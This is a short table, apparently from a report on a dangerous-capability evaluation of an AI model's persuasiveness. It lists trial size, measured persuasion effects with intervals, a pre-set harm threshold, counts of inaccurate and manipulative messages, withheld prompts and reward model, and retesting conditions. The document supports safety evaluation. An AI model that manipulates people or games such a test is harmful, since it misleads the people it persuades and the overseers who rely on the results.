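| Participants | 1,100 UK adults, half of them in a control group |
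| Result with uncertainty | 10.6 pp, with a 95% interval from 8.2 to 13.0 pp |
| Result without search | 10.0 pp in an earlier trial, with an interval from 8.0 to 12.0 pp |
| Result that would count as reaching the threshold | An upper limit of 14 pp or more, fixed before the trial, with the argument that links it to severe harm |
| Allowance for untested methods | Less than 1 pp, with the evidence for that figure |
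| Actions and lasting effects | Average donation, and opinions one month later |
| Means of persuasion | Share of inaccurate claims and of manipulative messages, with and without search |
| Withheld details | The prompts and reward model, which a government institute has examined |
| Disagreements | One reviewer thought the ring would have more records |
| Time to act on the result | Four weeks between the final result and the planned release |
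| Conditions for retesting | Evidence that a new method could add 1 pp, or six months, whichever comes first |
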